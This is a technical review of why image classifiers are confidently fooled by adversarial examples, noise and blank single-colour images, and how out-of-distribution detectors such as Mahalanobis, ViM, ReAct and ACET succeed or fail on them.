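| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog is labeled "cat", for instance, a network that relies only on visible shapes will call real dogs cats, and it will get every other class wrong in the same way. The network in the last row was right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so the small changes must have contained information about the target class that also holds for real photographs.

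Someone could run the same test on fooling images by training a new network on static, using the labels another classifier gave it. If the new network then recognised photographs, the static would contain real evidence of the classes, even though it looks meaningless.

People may be able to see these patterns after all. Menn and colleagues computed changes that made 270 ImageNet classifiers mislabel a photograph, using ten noisy copies of the photograph for each classifier. They then averaged the changes, which cancelled out much of the noise in the individual ones. Twelve people saw the averaged changes without the photographs and matched them to 20 classes with 80.7% accuracy. Changes from one of the attack methods lowered the accuracy of four other classifiers from 81.8% to 13.2% when added to the photographs with every pixel moved by 0.02.

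The participants mainly recognised the original object, which the attack was erasing. This is good evidence that attacks weaken visible features, but it doesn't show whether the patterns from which Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned a new class were visible. Averaging over 270 networks may also bring out the visible part of a change and remove faint patterns that only some of the networks use.

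Not all adversarial examples depend on predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit accidents in one trained network. To tell them apart, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights. They measured how much an attack moved the copies' average prediction, then divided this by the usual difference in prediction between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug, and a score near 1 means that the attack moved the copies' prediction about as much as a real change of class would.

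On CIFAR-10, the weakest attacks often produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the copies shared. Randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the images also undid most of the bugs. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but examples designed not to fool the copies kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label.

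Fooling images may also reflect a mixture of patterns in the data and quirks of individual networks. Two copies of Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet network gave most of the images the same label, but rarely both with near-certain confidence. Agreement between copies is imperfect evidence of a pattern in the data because the copies also share an architecture. If zero padding produced the same false edges in every copy, Crawford and colleagues' score could count the resulting response as a shared feature.

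### Features that share directions

Work since 2025 has connected adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 penultimate features. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions, so some of the class directions must overlap.

If feature *i* has activation *a<sub>i</sub>* and a direction *v<sub>i</sub>* of length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

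$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small on photographs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. For example, fifty features that each overlap with *j* by 0.1 and have an activation of 0.2 add 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading. This is the aligned-change calculation with features in place of pixels.

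*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in small networks that had to pass evidence about many classes through a narrow layer. In this artificial task, the right answer after any change is known exactly. The attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred to another network only 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way.

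The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared the overlaps between class directions with an attack's effect on the logits of uninvolved classes. The correlation was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes through two dimensions and 0.16 with ten dimensions. But using two dimensions also lowered accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for ten. Strong regularisation produced a similar effect without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

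In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made attacks on small networks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18 they had to measure superposition indirectly, with sparse autoencoders. Images altered by repeated gradient steps activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as unaltered photographs did, while a single gradient-sign step barely changed the number.

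The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. The activations might instead vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples without a way to control it in a real network.

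Interference could be even greater in optimised images than in adversarial examples, because optimised images need not stay close to a photograph. Some of their excess activation could come from many overlapping features that rarely occur together in photographs. These experiments tested only small changes, so they provide no direct evidence of this.

### Changes that the network ignores

Networks also make the opposite error of giving the same output when the picture changes in a way that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) report in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that one can change the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the hidden activations.

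ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 penultimate features, so near any typical image there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the features almost unchanged. Ideally, most of these directions would affect only irrelevant detail. Surprisingly, changing the object itself can also leave the features almost unchanged.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the standard training penalty. A network can keep the penalty low by using cues that separate the training classes, without using every cue that people consider essential. In the earlier fish and bird example, replacing a fish with a bird on a blue background lowers the logit gap from 5.14 to 0.74 and the probability of "fish" from 99.4% to 68%, but the label doesn't change. A classifier that used only the background would give exactly the same output for both pictures.

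In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained to resist changes up to a certain size were more likely than ordinary networks to miss meaningful changes within that limit. For example, if erasing a short stroke turns one digit into another, a network that has learned to ignore changes of that size will still label the image as the original digit.

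### Which explanations cover a sheet of colour

Near-linearity explains part of the behaviour. After the usual normalisation, a black or pure red sheet has about twice the norm of a typical photograph, so the network's outputs could be somewhat more extreme. But nobody has aligned the sheet with the network's weights, and it matches only filters that happen to favour that colour everywhere. We cannot predict from near-linearity alone which label the sheet will get or whether the confidence will be high.

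Non-robust features are a poor explanation, because a plain sheet contains no faint patterns except those that padding creates inside the network. The sheet's colour is also too strong a cue for a small attack to reverse. In the earlier example, blueness ranges from 0 for grey to 0.6 for deep water, and an attack limited to 8/255 can change it by only 0.06. If blue predicts "fish", it is a robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, even though it is a shortcut. Robust networks do learn shortcuts, such as the bird feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues found in one.

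Excessive invariance can explain the label of a single-colour image if the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as using water to recognise fish. If the water in a fish photograph were extended until it covered the fish, then smoothed into a single blue, the image would lose all its class content but keep its label. If the label instead depends on how the classifier happens to extrapolate, the blue image need not get the same label as the photograph, and excessive invariance does not explain the result.

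### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. In the form that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the aim is to find weights *θ* that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\right],$$

where *L* is the training penalty for image *x* with label *y*. For each batch of photographs, the program first searches for the allowed change *δ* that raises the penalty most, usually with repeated gradient steps. It then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on the changed photographs, and repeats the process.

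For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner search has an exact answer. The worst change lowers the score of the right class by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. If pixel *i* favours the right class by *μ<sub>i</sub>* on average, and its weight *w<sub>i</sub>* has the matching sign, the pixel contributes

$$|w_i|\,(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon)$$

to the average score under attack. With *ε* = 0.03, a pixel with an average difference of 0.2 is still useful, but one with a difference of 0.01 does more harm than good. Adversarial training therefore tends to reduce the weights on faint patterns.

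Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training, which mixed ordinary digits with altered ones. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Random changes rarely align with the network's weights, so training on them does little to reduce errors on changes that do.

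The resulting networks are also easier for people to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the weights became more localised. Gorton and Lewis credit Engstrom and colleagues (2019) with showing that units in robust networks correspond better to concepts people understand. Menn and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues (2019) as part of the evidence that the gradients become more meaningful to people. Optimisation follows these gradients to produce an image, which helps explain why images from robust networks are easier to recognise.

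It is less clear whether their activations also come closer to the highest activations that photographs produce. In the earlier weighted-sum calculation, the optimised image had ten times the activation of a photograph whose cosine with the weights was 0.1. If training against attacks shifted the weights towards the broad patterns in photographs and raised that cosine to 0.3, the optimised image would have only 3.3 times the photograph's activation.

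But adversarial training limits the penalty, not the activation of each unit. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied attacks to hidden layers instead of pixels, networks with unbounded units learned to make their activations very large, which reduced the attacks' effect. One could test the effect of adversarial training by repeating Borowski and colleagues' comparison in two networks that differ only in whether they had this training. It would need to use the ratio of optimised to natural activation, because the two networks may have different typical activations.

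### Robust nearby, confident far away

Even perfect resistance to small changes guarantees nothing about a blank image, because the inner search covers only images close to a photograph. In the previous section's invented classifier, the fish–bird gap is 20 max(0, *q* − 0.75), and blueness *q* is at most 0.6 in any training photograph. An attack limited to 8/255 can raise *q* only to 0.66, so the gap stays at zero. The classifier still labels a pure blue image "fish" with 99.3% confidence.

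More adversarial training around the same photographs would not stop a classifier from confidently labeling unnatural images far from them, because the training penalty depends only on the classifier's behavior near the photographs. The theorem that ReLU networks can be highly confident far from their training data also applies to robust networks, since it does not depend on how the weights were trained.

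### Training for low confidence on noise

A more direct remedy is to include meaningless images in training and penalise the classifier for being confident about them. CEDA, the simpler of two methods from Hein and colleagues, adds one of their blurred, full-contrast noise images for every training photograph.

Their other method, ACET, also searches around each noise image *z* for the most confident response. It minimises

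$$\text{penalty on photographs} + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert \le 0.3} \log\big(\text{confidence at } u\big)\right],$$

where each value of *u* can differ from *z* by at most 0.3. This has the same min–max form as adversarial training, but the search starts from noise and the target is equal probabilities for all classes. The results for CIFAR-10 show how much the search adds:

| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
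|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test photographs | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Mean confidence, noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mean confidence, noise after a search | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Mean confidence, house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Mean confidence, CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Mean confidence, adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

CEDA lowers confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes, but searching near the noise for images that raise confidence almost completely undoes the improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network to make no errors on random noise, and a single gradient-sign step could still fool it. ACET withstands the search near noise, even though the search takes 200 steps in the test and only 40 in training.

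The improvement extends to some other images. Confidence on house numbers falls sharply, and ACET also lowers confidence on adversarial examples, which neither method used in training. Confidence is unchanged on photographs of CIFAR-100 classes, which are similar in structure to the training photographs. Hein and colleagues mention similar work by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, who penalise confidence on large collections of unrelated images instead of noise.

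Across the four datasets, ACET changed the test error by less than half a percentage point, although on MNIST the error rose from 0.51% to 0.66%. Training with ACET takes much more computation than ordinary training, because every noise image needs 40 gradient steps before the network can learn from it. By a simple count, it takes about 42 times as many passes through the network for the same photographs.

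Networks trained with ACET also remain overconfident on some images within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues repeated their test of scaling up noise and bringing it back into that range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 3.4% of the images with the CIFAR-10 network and 50.2% with the house-number network, compared with nearly all of them after ordinary training. Many of these images are nearly white, unlike the noise used in training.

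Single-colour images are also outside the trained region. Every noise image in ACET spans the full range from 0 to 1, and the search can change each pixel value by at most 0.3, so it can never produce a uniform black, white or grey image. Any reduction in confidence on these images would have to come from generalisation, as it did for house numbers.

Adding plain sheets to the training noise would be easy and might directly lower the network's confidence on them. It could also make the network less sure about ordinary objects photographed against plain backgrounds. A test would therefore need to include both the sheets and such photographs.

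## Why OOD detectors accept some blank images

An OOD detector gives each image a single score and rejects any that score below a threshold. Some detectors compute the score from the logits alone, while others use the penultimate-layer features directly, so a blank image can pass one detector and fail another on the same network. In tests on one convolutional network, a confidence-based detector rejected every blank image, while two feature-based detectors accepted them all.

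### Four detector scores

The four scores below work on an already trained network, unlike ACET and related methods, which change the training. A higher score means a more normal image, and the usual threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

The simplest score, maximum softmax probability, is the classifier's confidence:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k\, p_k.$$

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports a confidence threshold of 38% for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. An image can therefore pass with much less confidence than classifiers assign to fooling images.

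The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy score is always at least as large as the top logit, and with 1,000 classes it exceeds the top logit by at most 6.9. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 but leaves the confidence unchanged. In the invented cat, car and frog network from the first section, the coloured sheet has much lower confidence than the photograph but a higher energy score (16.7 against 8.0), because its logits are higher.

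The Mahalanobis score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features *h* to the nearest class average *μ<sub>c</sub>*, with the sign reversed:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix *Σ* describes how training images vary around their own class averages, and all classes share it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined both kinds of information. They argue that logits discard part of the features, because some changes to *h* have no effect on *Wh*. Their method, virtual-logit matching, has three steps:

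1. Shift the features so that the logits no longer need biases, then find the directions in which the training images' features are largest. In a network with 2,048 features, Bitterwolf and colleagues kept 1,000 directions.
2. Remove the part of the image's features that lies along those directions. The remainder, *r*, is the residual.
3. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant *α* to get the logit of an imaginary "unfamiliar" class. The constant makes this virtual logit equal, on average over training images, to the largest real logit.

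The detector rejects an image if the softmax gives the imaginary class too high a probability. This is equivalent to using the score

$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert.$$

A photograph with an energy score of 12 and a virtual logit of 11 scores 1. If its residual were twice as long, it would score −10.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on four sets of OOD images. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a random normal image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. On a large residual network called BiT, ViM averaged 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method.

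### Clipping large activations

A few very large features can raise the energy score, as they did for the coloured sheet. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that OOD photographs often produce such features. They averaged the activation of each unit in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 over many images. The averages were nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet photographs, but varied much more on photographs of plants from outside the ImageNet classes, with sharp peaks at some units. Random noise images showed a pattern similar to the plant photographs.

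Their remedy, ReAct, replaces each feature above a limit *c* with *c* before computing the logits:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i,\, c).$$

In the invented network, the sheet activates the unit at 30, above the unit's natural maximum of 10. Clipping the activation to 10 lowers each of the sheet's logits by 10 and its energy score from 16.7 to 6.7. The photograph keeps its score of 8.0, so a threshold of 7 now separates the two.

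Sun and colleagues set the limit from the activations that normal images produce. They measured the false positive rate (FPR) of the energy score on four collections of OOD images and averaged the results:

| Share of normal activations below the limit | Limit *c* | Mean FPR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99% | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95% | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
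| 90% | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65% | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

A limit that is too low also removes differences between normal and OOD images. The best setting reduced the FPR from 55.7% to 20.4% on the plants but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on a collection of textures.

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation contributes to the large activations, because it rescales OOD images with statistics from the training photographs. When they used statistics from the OOD images instead, the large activations disappeared and the AUROC on the plants rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, but doing this requires knowing in advance which images are OOD. The training statistics cannot be the only cause, because ReAct also helped a network with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately. It lowered that network's mean FPR from 66.3% to 51.6%.

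ReAct's performance depends heavily on the network. Bitterwolf and colleagues later tested it on a different ResNet-50, using photographs they had individually checked for ImageNet objects. The mean FPR rose from 77.9% with the plain energy score to 97.4% with ReAct. They set the limit to clip 1% of normal activations. The same setting had helped in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so it does not alone explain the reversal. The two networks came from different training runs and had ImageNet accuracies of 80.4% and 75.1%.

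Clipping can also make a detector accept more blank images. On an EfficientNetV2 network, it raised the share of single-colour images accepted from 3.2% to 27.8%. This could happen if clipping lowers the scores of photographs, and therefore the threshold, more than it lowers the scores of blank images. For example, if the threshold falls from 12 to 7 while a blank image's score falls only from 9 to 8, the detector accepts an image it would have rejected without clipping.

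### Seventeen tests with synthetic images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of synthetic images, which they call unit tests. Four sets contain blank images: black, white, shades of grey, and random single colours. The others contain noise, stripes, blocks of colour, and smooth or blob-like patterns. Each set has 400 images, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of them.

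The table gives the percentage accepted in five of these tests. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that uses design choices from transformers. Pretraining here means earlier training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes.

| Network | Score | Black | White | Greys | Single colours | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
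| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | Confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The 400 files in each of the black and white sets differ only in size and format, so once the program has resized them, the network receives essentially the same picture 400 times. These results are therefore less informative than results from 400 different images. The greys and single colours do vary, so 46% means that the detector accepted 184 of 400 shades.

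None of the plain sheets gave these three networks enough confidence to pass, so none came close to being a fooling image. Adding stripes to the first ConvNeXt's sheets changed this. Stripes have edges and a repeating pattern, which may resemble cues for real classes, as the patterns that fooled AlexNet did.

Confidence is not a reliable score for blank images in every network. In a pretrained BiT network, the confidence score accepted 13.5% of the single-colour images and failed 11 of the 17 tests, while the Mahalanobis score and ViM passed all 17. The opposite pattern was more common. The Mahalanobis score, a variant called relative Mahalanobis, and ViM each failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 networks. A score based on the angle between an image's features and the class averages failed more than one test on only seven.

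### A candidate explanation

Bitterwolf and colleagues report these failures but do not explain them. A possible explanation is that blank images vary too little from the average, while a detector with a single threshold rejects only images that vary too much.

In many dimensions, even normal points lie far from the centre. If the 2,048 penultimate features of a class follow a normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class average has a mean of exactly 2,048 and a standard deviation of

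$$\sqrt{2 \times 2048} = 64.$$

Each independent direction adds 1 to the squared distance on average. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images would then be about 2,153. If a blank image's features deviate from the average only half as much as a typical photograph's, its squared distance is 512. That is 24 standard deviations below the mean squared distance, and almost no photograph would be that close to the average. The detector rejects only images whose squared distance exceeds 2,153, so it accepts the blank image as exceptionally typical.

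A second threshold to reject distances that are too small would catch such an image. The calculation may also explain why networks differ. If a network's classes form tight, well-separated clusters, an image in the middle of the whole collection may still be far from every class average, and the Mahalanobis score would then reject it.

ViM has a similar weakness. Because of how Wang and colleagues choose *α*, the average score of the training images equals the average of −ln(confidence), which cannot exceed ln 1000, or 6.9. For photographs with a confidence of 80%, this average is only 0.22. An image whose shifted features were all zero would have equal logits and no residual, so it would score the full 6.9. Its confidence would be 0.1%, so a confidence threshold would reject it.

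A blank image can pass even if its features are not exactly zero. Suppose the largest logit averages 10 across the training photographs, so the virtual logit also averages 10, and suppose the threshold is 0. A blank image whose real logits are all 0 has an energy score of 6.9. It passes if its virtual logit is below 6.9, that is, if its residual is less than 69% as long as the photographs' average.

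Some indirect evidence supports this account. Kang and colleagues found that feature vectors often shrink on unfamiliar images. This is compatible with the sharp peaks that Sun and colleagues observed, because a vector can have a smaller norm and still have a few large entries. For example, a vector of 100 ones has a norm of 10, while a vector of four threes and 96 zeros has a norm of 6.

Results from one vision transformer, trained only on ImageNet-1K, also fit the explanation. Its Mahalanobis detector accepted 80.8% of the greys but rejected black and white. Normalisation maps middle greys to values close to zero, and black and white to opposite extremes.

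But small features cannot fully explain ConvNeXt's behaviour. It applies layer normalisation just before its last layer, so its features cannot simply shrink to zero.

A second problem is that the relative Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image on the pretrained ConvNeXt. This score is an image's squared distance to the average of all training images minus its squared distance to the nearest class average. For a photograph, both squared distances are around 2,048 and largely cancel. For an image at the overall average, the first distance is zero, so the image loses the advantage of being central. If blank images passed only because they were central, this score should have rejected many of them.

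A modified version of the explanation avoids both problems. The features of a blank image could be far from the average, provided that they differ from it mainly in directions where photographs also vary a lot. Suppose features have a standard deviation of 10 in ten directions and 1 in the other 2,038. A blank image that deviates by 20 in each of the ten directions and by nothing elsewhere has a squared Mahalanobis distance of

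$$10 \times \left(\frac{20}{10}\right)^2 = 40.$$

Its ordinary squared distance is 4,000, more than the photographs' average of 3,038, yet by the Mahalanobis score it is far more typical than any of them. If ViM kept those ten directions, the residual would be zero. A blank image has no objects, textures or fine detail, so it plausibly leaves most of the other directions unused.

In other networks, blank images may have features like those of photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour score, which rescales every image's features to the same length and measures the distance to the 1,000th-closest training image. On DeiT3, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, this score accepted every image in all four blank sets. The blank images' features must therefore have pointed in a similar direction to those of many photographs.

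Recording each image's distance would test these explanations better than counting how many images the detector accepts. For a network with 2,048 features, squared distances far below 2,048 would support the idea that blank images vary too little. Splitting each distance into parts from high-variance and low-variance directions would test the modified version of that idea.

### When the colour of an artefact matters

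*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied much smaller patches of colour and found evidence that high-variance directions can hide unusual features. It compared 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images with added or naturally occurring artefacts, such as ink marks on photographs of skin.

One study found that artefacts were usually easier to detect when they looked like something the network had already learned. For example, a network that classifies skin lesions relies on a reddish-brown area, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The study is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

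The artefacts might have differed in more than colour, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the colour charts that appear beside some lesions. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey ones the average colour of a lesion. Most methods still detected the lesion-coloured charts better.

In a second control, the researchers changed what the networks had learned. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and then added squares covering 1% of the image. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers retrained the networks on copies of the X-rays with the heart darkened, dark squares became easier to detect. How easily a square was detected could therefore depend on the appearance of the object the network had learned to recognise.

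On the real skin images, methods that use features from the network's hidden layers lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's. Methods based mainly on the output or penultimate layer lost 1.5 points. Many of the hidden-layer methods still detected colour charts more accurately, so the second group is not better overall.

Anthony and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the calculation with ten high-variance directions. The features that respond to artefact colour also tend to vary a lot among normal images (a rank correlation of 0.47), and the Mahalanobis score gives such variation little weight. To test this, they removed the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of the charts. This narrowed the difference between ink colours for several methods, even though the directions came from the charts.

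The colour effect may not extend to blank images, which, unlike a normal image with a small artefact, contain nothing else. Anthony and colleagues left out colour charts covering more than 10% of the picture because detectors detected those easily regardless of colour. The study still shows that large colour differences can lie in directions to which a detector is largely insensitive.

### High likelihood for constant images

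Another way to detect OOD inputs is to train a generative model on normal images and reject any image to which it gives a low likelihood. The model estimates a probability density, which is higher where normal images should be more concentrated. But as Sun and colleagues note, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that deep generative models can also give OOD images high likelihoods.

The high-dimensional calculation helps explain how this can happen for a constant image. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. With 2,048 features, the density at the centre is *e*<sup>1024</sup> times that of a typical point. Yet samples almost never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume.

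Coin tosses have the same property. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. No one would expect to see it, because far more sequences have about 600 heads.

A simple pixel model shows how a blank image can have the highest likelihood. Suppose the model predicts that each pixel value equals its neighbour's, with a normally distributed error. In a typical photograph, the average squared error matches the model's variance, so the errors lower the log-likelihood by an average of 0.5 per value. A blank image has no errors, so over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized image, its log-likelihood is about 75,000 higher than the photograph's. The model correctly treats neighbouring pixels as likely to be similar, but a detector that rejects only low likelihoods will also accept images whose neighbouring pixels are more similar than those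 in real photographs.

Real generative models are more complicated, but simple regularities can dominate their likelihoods too. A blank image is all background, and according to Anthony and colleagues, earlier studies found that density-based detectors can fail when background regions dominate an image's low-level statistics.

### Rejecting an image and classifying it correctly

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two problems. If an image shows an object that isn't on the classifier's list of labels, every label is wrong and the detector should reject the image. If it shows a familiar object under new conditions, such as a sketch of a dog, a robust classifier should still label it correctly. Sun and colleagues study only the first problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no ImageNet object, so by their definition it would be a mistake to reject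 the sketch of a dog.

Anthony and colleagues' skin images belong to the second kind, because the lesion is still visible beside the ink and still has a correct diagnosis. In their tests, the loss of classification accuracy for each ink colour correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis score detected that colour, though this estimate is imprecise because they tested only a handful of colours. Some poorly detected colours still lowered accuracy substantially, black by 9 percentage points and purple by 20.

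A blank image has no correct label, so it can test only whether a detector rejects it. Checking whether that result predicts rejection of real photographs requires photographs that contain no objects the classifier was trained to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected random samples from popular test collections and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from one set of scenes and 25.6% from a set of textures. If a classifier correctly recognises a small pole beside a desert road, a test that uses such images counts its confidence as an error.

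They therefore made their own collection, NINCO, with 5,879 individually checked photographs in 64 classes. The table compares their results on the unit tests with those on real OOD photographs for four networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Each cell gives the number of unit tests failed, out of 17, followed by the mean FPR on NINCO.

| Network | Confidence | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0; 51.9% | 0; 27.5% | 2; 32.6% |
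| ConvNeXt | 1; 47.2% | 4; 49.6% | 4; 41.5% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 4; 50.7% | 0; 62.9% | 0; 53.5% |
| BiT | 11; 67.8% | 0; 50.0% | 0; 40.7% |

The unit tests predict which detection scores work better on BiT, but not on the other networks. ViM failed four tests on ConvNeXt but still had the lowest FPR on photographs. On EfficientNetV2, the confidence score failed four tests but did best. On the vision transformer, the confidence and Mahalanobis scores both passed every test, yet confidence accepted almost twice as many OOD photographs as the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour score also passed every test on that network, but its mean FPR was 62.7%.

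Real photographs are often difficult for a different reason, because they closely resemble a known class. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score had the lowest mean FPR on NINCO and accepted no blank images, which a detector can reject without making fine distinctions. But it accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which ImageNet classifiers often label "sea lion", and 84% of the doughnuts, which it often mistook for bagels.

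Blank images are still worth testing because a broken or covered camera can produce them. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed unit tests separately from the mean FPR on photographs. If a class of black images were added to 64 classes of real objects and the detector accepted every black image, the mean would barely change, but in a camera system that failure could matter more than mislabelling a real object.
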